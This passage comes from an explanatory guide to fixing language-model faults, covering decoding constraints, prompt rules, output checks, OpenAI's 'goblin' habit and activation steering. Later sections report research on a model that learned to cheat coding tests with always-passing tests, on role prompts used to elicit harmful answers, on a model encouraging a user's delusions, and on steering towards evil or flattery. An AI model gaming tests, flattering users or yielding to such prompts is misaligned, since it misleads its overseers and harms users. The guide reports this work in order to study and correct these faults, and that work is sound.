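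The evidence for GenNI is two worked cases by a model developer, one about restaurants and one about dates. The paper includes no user study or before-and-after error counts. The method also needs a model trained to produce these labels, so a team can't simply add it to an existing chatbot.

### Masking tokens that break a format

Decoding constraints on current models mostly concern format. A program that reads a model's answer often needs it in JSON, a standard way of writing data as named fields. A JSON schema lists the fields and the values each may take. Before choosing each token, the decoder works out which tokens could still lead to an answer that fits the schema, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to one.

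Suppose the shop's bot has to fill in a field for the refund period, and the schema requires a whole number of days:

| Next token | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53 |
| 14 | 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.85 ≈ 0.47 |
| two (as in "two weeks") | 0.10 | 0 |
| a (as in "a month") | 0.05 | 0 |

The answer will now have the right format, but the chance that it is correct has fallen from 0.50 to 0.47, because "two weeks" was also a correct answer.

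A mask does more damage when it blocks nearly all the probability. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that would write 89,000 where the format allows no comma. Suppose that after "89" the comma has probability 0.95, "000" has 0.03, "0000" has 0.01, and stopping has 0.01. Blocking the comma leaves a total of 0.05, and dividing by that total raises the other three probabilities to 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The model then writes 890000 or 89 in two cases out of five, although 98% of the original probability led to the right amount.

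Masks can also ban words. Spinner and colleagues could not ban "raspberries" through the prompt, but a mask would reliably block it if it covered every way of splitting the word into tokens. However, the next most probable berry might be just as wrong.

Geng and colleagues tested six systems that enforce schemas on about 10,000 real schemas. A small Llama model produced valid output for 90% of the function-call schemas without constraints and for 96% with Guidance, an open-source system. On a set of hard schemas with 100 to 500 fields, the rates were 13% and 41%. OpenAI's system accepted only 9% of the hard schemas, but its output was valid for all of those. XGrammar accepted far more, but in the official JSON Schema tests it let some invalid output through in 38 of 45 categories. A team that relies on a format should therefore still check the output.

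Enforcement needn't be slow. A larger Llama model took about 15 milliseconds per token without constraints and 6 with Guidance, which fills in tokens directly when the schema allows only one option. Two other systems took about 30. (The Guidance project hosts the benchmark, and the figures date from January 2025.)

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured how often answers in the right format contain wrong values. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the answer with the correct one. GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were correct, and 46.9% of its answers were correct throughout. The highest share of correct values for any model was 83.0% on ordinary text and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. The scoring is strict and counts "United States" as wrong where the reference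 has "American". Even so, a perfect decoding mask could add less than one percentage point to GPT-5.4's compliance and wouldn't correct wrong values in answers that already followed the schema.

### The dispute over format and reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that strict formats can make models worse at tasks that need reasoning but can help with classification, where the model picks from a fixed list. When the models first answered in ordinary prose and then converted the answer to the required format, most did about as well as with no format.

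Will Kurt replied the same year that the losses came from inadequate prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues followed Kurt's set-up on three reasoning tasks, using a format with a field for reasoning followed by a field for the answer. On school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B got 80.1% right when the format was not enforced and between 81.6% and 83.8% when it was, depending on the system. On the other two tasks, enforcing the format made no difference or raised accuracy by up to 3.3 percentage points.

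These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A model that must put its answer in the first field can't reason in the text before answering. Geng and colleagues' format allowed that reasoning, as did the conversion from prose that worked well for Tam and colleagues. Geng and colleagues tested only one fairly small model on these tasks, so their gains may not carry over to other models, but they do show that enforcement need not harm reasoning. Papay and Klinger describe a 2025 method that lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only to the output that follows. When a model's reasoning is switched off, a team can get much of the same benefit by putting a reasoning field first.

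### Widening the beam instead

The other remedy for the "dunkel" sentence is the larger K that Strobelt and colleagues suggested. It needs no rule about German words, but it affects every translation.

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) varied the beam width for eight language pairs. In almost all cases, quality rose to a peak as the beam widened and then fell. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Dividing a translation's log-probability by its length moved most of the peaks to widths between 30 and 50, but quality still fell beyond them. Quality fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations.

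Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, went all the way and removed search errors entirely. Adding a token to a text always lowers its probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation that had become less probable than the best complete one found so far. This made it feasible to find the most probable translation of each of 2,169 English sentences into German:

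| Search | BLEU | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, K = 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the model's most probable output was an empty text. This can happen because the probability of a text shrinks with each added word. Suppose a good translation has 20 words, and the model assigns each word and the end marker a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.7²¹ ≈ 0.0006. If the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately, the empty text is more probable. A narrow beam drops the empty text at the first step, because many possible first words are more probable than the end marker. A very wide beam can keep it until the other texts have grown long enough to be less probable.

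The narrow beam had masked an error in the model's probabilities. Forbidding very short translations didn't solve the problem, because the search then often returned translations close to the minimum length. When Stahlberg and Byrne divided the log-probability by length, exact search produced translations of about the right length, but they scored 36.4 on a subset of the sentences, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search with K = 10.

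Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, had more success with a bonus for each word, tuned for the beam width. With a beam width of 1,000 and no bonus, 37.3% of their Russian-English system's translations were empty. With the bonus, the system at that width scored 0.8 BLEU points higher than the uncorrected system at a width of 10, though slightly below the best corrected result.

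A small increase in K could still help the "dunkel" model, whose search may well have been too narrow. To find out, the analyst would have to try several values of K on a large set of sentences and check the length of the translations as well as their quality.

### What a constraint can express

A decoder can enforce a requirement if a program can check it while the model generates the text. That covers required terms, banned words, number formats and lists of allowed values.

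It is harder to write a constraint that makes a reply true. Suppose the shop requires every reply about the refund period to contain "14 days". The bot could satisfy this rule with a false reply, such as "You have 30 days, or 14 days for sale items". It is also difficult to detect when the rule applies, because a customer might ask "Can I send these back after three weeks?", which contains neither "refund" nor "days". A schema could allow only the value 14, but then the shop has answered the question itself and must remember to update the schema when its policy changes.

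Another option is to have the model write a placeholder, which a program replaces with the current number from the shop's records. Some translation systems handle names and terms this way, but Hokamp and Liu point out that the model needs training data with placeholders in it, and that it can't take account of the words they stand for.

Tone and judgement are hard to control with rules of this kind. The shop can ban "unfortunately", but a reply can be cold without it. A list of words also can't determine whether a customer whose parcel arrived late deserves an exception.

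Most chatbots also sample their words, so there is no beam in which to try a forced phrase at different positions. The decoder could block the end of the reply until "14 days" appears, but the model might then keep generating text without including it. Papay and Klinger note that people now mostly put such requirements in the prompt, which works if the model can interpret the instruction and the user can accept an occasional failure.

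## Changing the instructions or filtering the output

Two replies in a hundred still say 30 days, and the shop can deal with these without changing the model or the decoder. The employee can add "Our refund period is 14 days" to the system prompt, which takes a minute, works on a closed model, and helps with questions that a keyword rule would miss. Or she can have a program check each reply before the customer sees it. Neither remedy changes the weights, so the model still tends to write "30", and the instruction or the check has to counteract that every time.

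### Patches with a condition

Many corrections, like the "dunkel" rule, are right only in some cases. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) lets developers state in ordinary language when a correction applies. The main example is a model that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative. One patch reads "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". It should apply to "The tacos were the bomb" but not to a sentence about the police finding a bomb in the restaurant.

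The system has two added parts. A gate estimates the probability g that the condition is true of the input, and an interpreter makes a new prediction with the patch's conclusion as a hint. The result is a weighted average:

patched prediction = g × interpreter's prediction + (1 − g) × original prediction

Suppose the original model gives the taco review a 0.30 chance of being positive, the interpreter gives it 0.95, and g is 0.90. The patched prediction is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885. For the police sentence, g should be close to zero, which leaves the original prediction almost unchanged.

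Both parts need one round of training on made-up examples before anyone writes a real patch. Many of these examples contain invented words such as "wug", whose meaning changes from one example to the next, so the model has to read the patch to get the answer right. After this training, developers can add, edit and delete patches without training the model any more.

Murty and colleagues tested patches for slang on real reviews and on a small set of sentences that use the same words literally, such as "The manager was a dope":

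| Method | Slang, % correct | Literal use, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| Keyword rules | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Patch placed in the prompt | 85.2 | 70.1 |
| Patch with gate and interpreter | 93.2 | 100.0 |

Putting the patch in the prompt made this model worse, because it tended to copy the conclusion whether or not the patch's condition applied. Murty and colleagues saw the same problem in GPT-3.

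The gate also sometimes applies patches to the wrong texts. On another task, deciding whether a text describes two people as married, seven patches together raised the model's score from 65.5 to 72.9 out of 100. But six lowered the score when used alone, one to 49.4, because the gate applied them to the wrong texts. With all seven available, the system picks the patch with the highest g, which was often the most suitable one. Even so, when the patches changed a prediction, the chosen patch's condition was true only 43% of the time.

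Patches can replace a lot of labelling. Fine-tuning needed more than 100 labelled examples to match the patches for marriages, and about as many for reviews that mention star ratings. For slang, 16 examples were enough, but the fine-tuned models then did worse on literal uses. All these models choose a label, though, while a chatbot has to write a whole reply. Chatbot developers now usually put the if-then sentence in the prompt and rely on the model to determine when it applies. Newer models do this far better than the one Murty and colleagues used.

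### Turning criticism into rules

Someone who dislikes a reply may not know what instruction would have prevented it. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google tool that writes the instruction for them. The user talks to a chatbot and sees three candidate replies at each turn. She can praise, criticise or rewrite one. If she praises a reply, the tool suggests three possible reasons, and she picks one or writes her own. The tool then turns her feedback into a general principle and adds it to the chatbot's prompt.

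Storing a principle drawn from a rewrite suits faults of tone, which are hard to express as a decoding constraint. Suppose the shop's bot answers a complaint about a late parcel curtly, and an employee rewrites the reply with an apology. The stored principle could be "Apologise when a parcel is late" or "Always begin with an apology". The rewrite fits both, so she should read the principle and try it on an ordinary question before keeping it.

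Policy Projector, the tool in *Policy Maps* (2024), starts from many outputs, which it shows as points on a map, and suggests concepts that describe groups of them. The user turns concepts into rules that specify what the model should do if a case matches. She can also filter the map by rule and read the outputs each rule covers, which helps her notice a condition that is too broad. In the shop's case, one rule based on a concept such as "applies expired offers" would cover both the 30-day refunds and the free gift wrapping.

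### What happens as rules accumulate

Adding a rule for every complaint soon makes a prompt long. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when given a single instruction, avoided forbidden words 95% of the time but wrote the required number of sentences only 73% of the time. If a model followed each of ten rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, its reply would satisfy all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

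Models also tend to follow each rule less often as more rules are added. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring a particular word. The strongest models' compliance held steady up to a point and then declined more sharply. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), compliance dropped distinctly for nearly all models once a prompt had more than 15 constraints. Between seven and 15, it fluctuated and seemed to depend more on which constraints were combined than on how many there were. The position of a constraint also mattered. Claude and Gemini models, for example, were more likely to follow constraints near the end of the prompt.

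Prompts for agents are often long. The instructions in the benchmark *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly, and *AGENTIF* suggests splitting such tasks into smaller ones with shorter instructions.

Part of the decline comes from rules that conflict, such as "Keep replies short" and "Always explain the full returns procedure". Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that these conflicts are an important reason why performance falls as instructions are added, and built a tool that scores how much instructions conflict. Ranking the instructions may not resolve a conflict. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites evidence that models don't reliably put system instructions above a user's, and that they respond more to signs of authority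 or expertise than to formal priority. If the shop's employee had added the 14-day sentence without deleting the holiday offer, the prompt would have contained two refund periods, and the bot might still have picked the wrong one.

These scores may understate how well long prompts work in practice, because a required word applies to every reply, while a rule about late parcels applies only when a parcel is late.

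### Checking the reply before it goes out

A check after generation adds nothing to the prompt unless the output fails. *DSPy Assertions* (2023) introduces assertions, which are checks of this kind written into a program that calls a language model. If an assertion fails, the program has the model try again. The program can also use assertions to find better examples for the prompt, so that fewer replies fail on the first try. The paper reports substantial gains on four case studies in how often outputs passed the checks and in the quality of the final results. Elder and colleagues also repair replies after generation, which raised the share of instructions that the replies followed by up to seven percentage points with two instructions and up to four with ten.

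A retry helps only if the check notices the fault. Suppose 2% of the shop's replies about refunds are wrong and the check catches 90% of those. If each retry has the same 2% chance of being wrong, the error rate after one retry is

0.002 + 0.018 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0024

The check missed most of the remaining errors, so a better check would help more than further retries. If something in the customer's wording triggers the "30", the retry may well repeat it.

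An assertion can be a search for "30 days", but that would also flag a correct reply about a 30-day guarantee. A classifier, a second model that reads the finished reply, can take the context into account. It can block the reply, send the question to a different model, or pass the conversation to an employee.

As with the model judges, even a small rate of false alarms matters when faults are rare. Suppose the bot sends 10,000 replies a day, 20 of them with the wrong refund period. A classifier that catches 18 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others also flags about 100 good replies. Blocking flagged replies would deny about 100 customers a correct answer, while with retries the false alarms would only add about 100 model calls. The shop could also run the classifier only on replies that mention a number of days. If there are 300 of those, including all 20 wrong ones, it would flag about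 three good replies.

The check also takes time. Chatbots usually display text as they write it, but a classifier that judges the whole reply can't run until the reply is finished. If writing takes five seconds and checking half a second, the customer looks at an empty screen for 5.5 seconds, or 11 if the first reply fails and the second passes. Separate checks for separate faults add more time. In the system built by Murty and colleagues, running time grows in proportion to the number of patches, because the gate has to test every patch's condition. They suggest first using a quick search to narrow the list to the most relevant patches.

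### How OpenAI's models came to mention goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that the company treated with both an instruction and changes to training. After it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began to look into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers asked the team to check those words too. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The words usually appeared in harmless metaphors, and the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

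With GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common. OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. In Nerdy's system prompt, OpenAI told the model to be a playful mentor who "must undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

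The prompt explained some of this, but not why goblins had become more common from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a reward scores the model's outputs and the weights change to make high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs with and without the creature words on the same tasks. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

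OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit had spread, the team tracked mentions of goblins during training with and without the prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours playful answers that happen to contain a goblin, the model writes more such answers, and some of them become examples for later fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

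The spread was much less even in the released products. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, citing OpenAI's chart, reports that mentions of goblins rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% with the Nerdy personality, 737% with Quirky, 265% with Friendly and 64% with the default, but fell with Efficient and Professional. A personality's prompt therefore seems to have affected how often the habit appeared, even if training had spread it to the whole model.

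OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone knew the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction there not to talk about goblins, pigeons and several other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

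### Recreating the spread in small models

OpenAI's evidence for the cause is strong but indirect, because it didn't publish a training run with only the reward removed. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on small open models. They fine-tuned each model to say "goblin" under one system prompt, then tested it under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others.

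They propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that produces activations similar to the default changes this persona, so the trained habit spreads to other prompts. A habit trained under a more distinctive prompt tends to stay with that prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models, the further a prompt was from the default, the more narrowly the habit stayed with it, with a correlation of 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

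Training under a playful persona should then have mostly confined goblin mentions to that persona, and in one test it did. After training under a prompt called "Playful Mentor", the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others. But when Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it again under a persona, the average gap was only 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the first stage. OpenAI's feedback loop may have worked similarly, with reused answers making goblin mentions part of the model's default behaviour and later rewards reinforcing them everywhere.

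Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to prevent the spread during training:

training loss = loss on the new task + difference from the original model without a system prompt

The second term penalises the model for changing how it answers when it has no system prompt. With this penalty, the Llama model still mentioned goblins in 64.0% of answers under the training prompt, but in only 6.1% under other prompts.

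### Treating the symptom or the cause

| | Instruction in Codex | Changes to reward and data |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Takes effect in the next session | Reaches users with a newly trained model |
| Reversal | Delete the line | Train again or return to an older model |
| Coverage | Prompts that contain the line | Every product that uses the new model |
| Who carries it | Whoever writes the prompt | The model's developer |

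Users can easily reverse the instruction with a command OpenAI published that starts Codex without the lines about goblins. The instruction also doesn't cover every use of GPT-5.5. A commenter on *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had asked the model in the web app for a wry sense of humour. After they told it they liked its goblins, goblins appeared in every other reply. A developer who builds a product on GPT-5.5 also has to discover the habit and write their own instruction.

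Model makers often leave developers to adjust a model's behavior through prompts. OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6 Astra says that the model is more likely than earlier ones to stop and ask for clarification, and offers developers a ready-made prompt that encourages it to continue. This approach is reasonable when developers want different behavior, but less reasonable for a fault that nobody wants, because every developer then has to maintain a correction that the maker could have made once.

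An instruction may also be too weak to override a habit learned in training. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, and it still accepted 26.2% of them, down from 100%, when a system prompt told it to refuse. In another experiment, a model learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on coding problems by writing a test that always passed. It cheated 49.8% of the time under the training prompt and 53.6% under one that forbade cheating. Adding a similar penalty during training kept cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested and preserved most of the improvement in accuracy.

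Other instructions are too strong. OpenAI instructed a model to use people's names less often, and some users later found that ChatGPT no longer addressed them by name unless they asked. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the company admitted it had overcorrected and began to roll out a fix in December 2026. A blanket ban can be wrong even when the complaint is fair. *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) describes a preprint on the habit of making a plain statement and immediately replacing it with a grander one. The preprint found early signs that models overuse this figure in some genres and underuse it in others, so a ban would make their writing worse in the genres where they already underuse it.

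Side effects can also appear in answers nobody was trying to change. The LessWrong post compared five GPT models with and without the Codex prompt. Asked whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without the prompt and "good" all ten times with it. The Codex prompt contains many other instructions, so the goblin line may not be the cause. Removing only that line and asking again would test this.

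PC Gamer called the instruction a "band aid solution" that left the root cause alone. That is true of GPT-5.5, whose training OpenAI could no longer change, but the instruction helped that model's users while OpenAI worked on the cause for later models. The company had taken about four months from the first count to withdraw the Nerdy personality. It is still unclear whether the changes to training helped later models, because OpenAI wrote its account before it released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, and nobody appears to have published a count of goblins for either. Asking them a few direct questions wouldn't settle this. GPT-5.5 mentioned no goblins in ten answers to the post's question about fantasy and adventure, which is compatible with a rate as high as one in four.

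The shop's correction belongs permanently in the prompt. The goblins came from training, but general training could not have taught the model one shop's refund policy. If the refund period changes to 21 days, the employee can edit one sentence, whereas a model fine-tuned to say "14" would need more training.

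## Steering the model's activations at run time

An instruction such as "Apologise when a parcel is late" has no strength setting. If the shop's bot still sounds curt, the employee can reword or repeat the instruction. With an open-weight model, she can also change the activations. The what-if tests inside the network changed them for a single reply. Steering changes them on every run until someone switches it off, without changing the weights.

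The simplest method adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector v, to a layer's activations h at every token:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the opposite way.

A developer can obtain v in several ways. For a difference of means, the developer runs the model on texts that show a behaviour and texts that don't, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts one average from the other. A sparse autoencoder feature also supplies a vector, the one it contributes when the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. Another method is to train v, with the model's weights frozen, until the steered model gives example replies a high probability. Single neurons may also supply v. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activations when it is active, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that these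 vectors steer open models about as well as trained methods do.

### A two-number example

Suppose a layer had only two activations. The bot apologises if the first exceeds 1, and promises a refund, regardless of the policy, if the second does.

The employee collects warm and curt replies. Their average activations are (1.3, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.2), so v = (1.0, 0.4). The second number isn't zero because the colleagues who wrote the warm replies also tended to offer refunds. For a complaint about a late parcel, the activations start at (0.2, 0.1):

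| α | Steered activations | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.7, 0.3) | Still curt |
| 1 | (1.2, 0.5) | Apologises |
| 2.5 | (2.7, 1.1) | Apologises and promises a refund |

Another customer asks for an exception to the policy, and the activations start at (0.2, 0.7). Setting α = 1, which worked for the first customer, moves them to (1.2, 1.1), and the model promises this customer a refund. A lower α would bring back the curt tone. It would be better to choose warm and curt examples that offer refunds equally often, which would bring the second number in v close to zero.

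Real models can respond to steering much less smoothly. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. These vectors were built as counterexamples, so ordinary ones may behave better, but a developer should still test the exact strength and combination of vectors they plan to deploy.

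### Clamping and capping

Adding pushes every input by the same amount. Clamping sets a feature to a chosen value c instead. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use, the change works out as

h' = h + (c − f)d

where f is the feature's current value and d its vector. With c = 5, a feature at 1 gets a push of 4d, and a feature at 7 gets a push of −2d. Switching off neurons, as in the test with 9.8 and 9.11, is clamping to zero.

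Capping acts only when the activations cross a limit. If v has length 1, the product h·v measures how far the activations lie in its direction. A lower limit τ then gives

h' = h + max(τ − h·v, 0) v

With τ = 0.8, steering adds 0.5v to activations at 0.3 and leaves those at 1.2 unchanged. This method suits faults that appear only when the model leaves its normal range.

### Steering against prompting

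*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning. It used two Gemma-2 models, with two and nine billion parameters, and tested 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. The model had to answer an ordinary question while bringing in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method could learn from 144 examples per concept. The researchers used five questions to choose the steering strength and another five for the test.

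A model judge scored the presence of the concept, the relevance to the question and the fluency as 0, 1 or 2, and combined them:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero anywhere gives zero overall.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (three methods) | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| Best trained steering vector | 0.543 |
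| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Raising the steering strength made answers less relevant with every method. The difference of means was also one of the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, scoring 0.942, where 0.5 is chance. Like the causal tracing results, this suggests that being able to detect a fault easily at some point in the model may not make that a good point to correct it.

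AxBench only loosely resembles debugging, because it tests inserting a topic that doesn't belong, while a developer with a faulty model usually wants to remove something. Its concepts are also often very narrow, as *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out, because they come from autoencoder features.

### The ranking in 2026

Prompting has since lost its first place on this benchmark. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes the activations at each token of the reply. The change was large at some tokens and almost absent at others, which is quite unlike adding the same αv everywhere. They therefore trained a method that computes the strength from the activations themselves:

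h' = h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × v

Here w and b are trained along with v. Applied at all layers, this method scored 0.871 on the smaller model, versus 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the larger, versus 1.075. In following formatting instructions, the best steering method beat prompting on only two of four models. Combining steering with prompting worked better. On the larger Gemma model, compliance rose from 85.7% with the prompt alone to 93.1% with steering added.

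Autoencoder features did better in a retest too. Wu and colleagues had relied on automatic feature labels, which the DECODE study found are often wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the strength for each feature. Their features came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a small set of added weights, but scored below prompting. They describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than in production. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) also reports that prompting did best on AxBench, but its steering method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion with all three models.

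A broader test makes the new first place look expensive. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and added measures of knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt without causing larger side effects on average. These are some of the results for the smaller model, on the judge's scale from 0 to 2:

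| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The last column covers questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The difference of means lost more than twice as much relevance in those languages as in English, so a team that tests only in English could badly underestimate the harm. Yang and colleagues' average counts every side effect equally, so a team that cares about only one or two might rank the methods differently. For most teams, a prompt is still the better first attempt.

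### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average score can hide cases that steering makes worse. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) tested vectors on 40 datasets, each about one behaviour, and found that the effect varied greatly from one input to the next. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in another, so the difficulty lies partly in the data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis, attributes part of the variation to models favouring certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". It also notes that vectors carried over best to new prompts when the model already tended towards the desired behaviour, which makes them less suited to correcting a firm habit.

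*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) put a number on the failures. Depending on how the researchers worded the training prompts, 29 to 43% of inputs moved in the opposite direction, although the average moved the right way. On the six hardest datasets, about half did. The researchers also found a warning sign that a developer can check in advance. Subtract the activations of each curt reply from those of its warm counterpart, and compare the resulting differences. If they point in similar directions, the vector is more likely to work reliably. (These experiments measured the model's preference between two answers, which is easier to score than a whole reply.)

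### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) apply the difference of means to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the procedure. The user supplies a trait and a short description, such as "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The target model answers questions under both sets of prompts, and the vector is the difference between its average activations under each set.

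The effect depends on the strength, α, as in the two-number example. With a vector for "evil", α = 0.5 made a model's advice slightly less ethical, 1.5 made the model suggest manipulation, and 2.5 produced extreme content. A negative α suppresses the trait.

The vector also has uses that don't involve steering the finished model. Its strength at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the reply will show the trait, so a system can raise an alarm before the model writes anything. Developers can also use the vector to flag training examples that are likely to change the model's character. During fine-tuning, they can add the vector for an unwanted trait so that the model doesn't have to change its weights in that direction to fit the data.

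The plain difference of means is a weak steering method here as well. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards evil, flattery and invented facts, at strengths that kept the replies as coherent as prompted ones. The difference of means scored 29 to 35 out of 100 for the trait, prompting scored 72 to 96, and their own method scored 84 to 96. These results all concern adding bad traits, whereas someone debugging a model would want to remove them, and a vector that adds flattery well may not remove it equally well.

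### Capping along the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) studies a fault that develops during a conversation, in which a model drifts from its default assistant character. Its researchers had models play 275 roles, such as hermit and ghost, and subtracted the average activations of these roles from those of the default character. The resulting direction measures how far a model has moved from that character. In simulated conversations, models stayed close to the assistant character while they helped with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like talks and in discussions of whether AI is conscious. In one such talk, Qwen 3 32B told a user whose family was worried about them, "You're not losing touch with reality."

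The researchers capped this drift by setting a lower limit at the 25th percentile of 912,000 measurements, which is roughly the average for the normal assistant. They applied the limit to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers. On 1,100 prompts that used a role to elicit harmful answers, the rate of harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, and scores did not drop on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When they replayed the conversation with the worried family, the capped model no longer encouraged the user's delusions.

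Without capping, such prompts succeeded at least 65% of the time, so a 60% reduction still leaves about a quarter of them working. The researchers also chose the best of many settings by its scores on these same tests, so the result is somewhat optimistic. They didn't test models trained to reason, and they describe moving the method into production as an open challenge.

### Steering only when a detector fires

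The shop wants a warmer tone for complaints, but has no reason to alter replies about shoe sizes. Conditional steering multiplies the push by a gate g, which is 1 when a detector fires and 0 otherwise:

h' = h + g × αv

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) builds the detector from a second vector that represents the condition. The system measures how closely the prompt's activations align with this vector. If the alignment passes a threshold, the system adds v at every token of the reply.

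Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations are complaints about late parcels, and v improves the reply in 80% of them. Steering every conversation improves the replies to 40 complaints and exposes the other 950 conversations to side effects. Now suppose the model is steered only when a detector fires, and the detector catches 90% of complaints and wrongly fires on 2% of the other conversations. Steering then improves the replies to 36 complaints and exposes only 19 other conversations to side effects.

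The check takes little computing, since it only compares two lists of numbers. Most of the added work is in collecting examples of the condition and choosing the layer and threshold, to which the method is highly sensitive. Even when the check correctly detected the condition, the model didn't always refuse as intended. The check also looks only at the prompt, so it misses problems that first appear in the reply. Newer methods, such as Heyman and Vandeputte's, check at each token. *GAPS* (2026) also gives each activation its own gate, which opens only when the current value looks more typical of the unwanted behaviour than of the wanted one.

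### Running it in a live system

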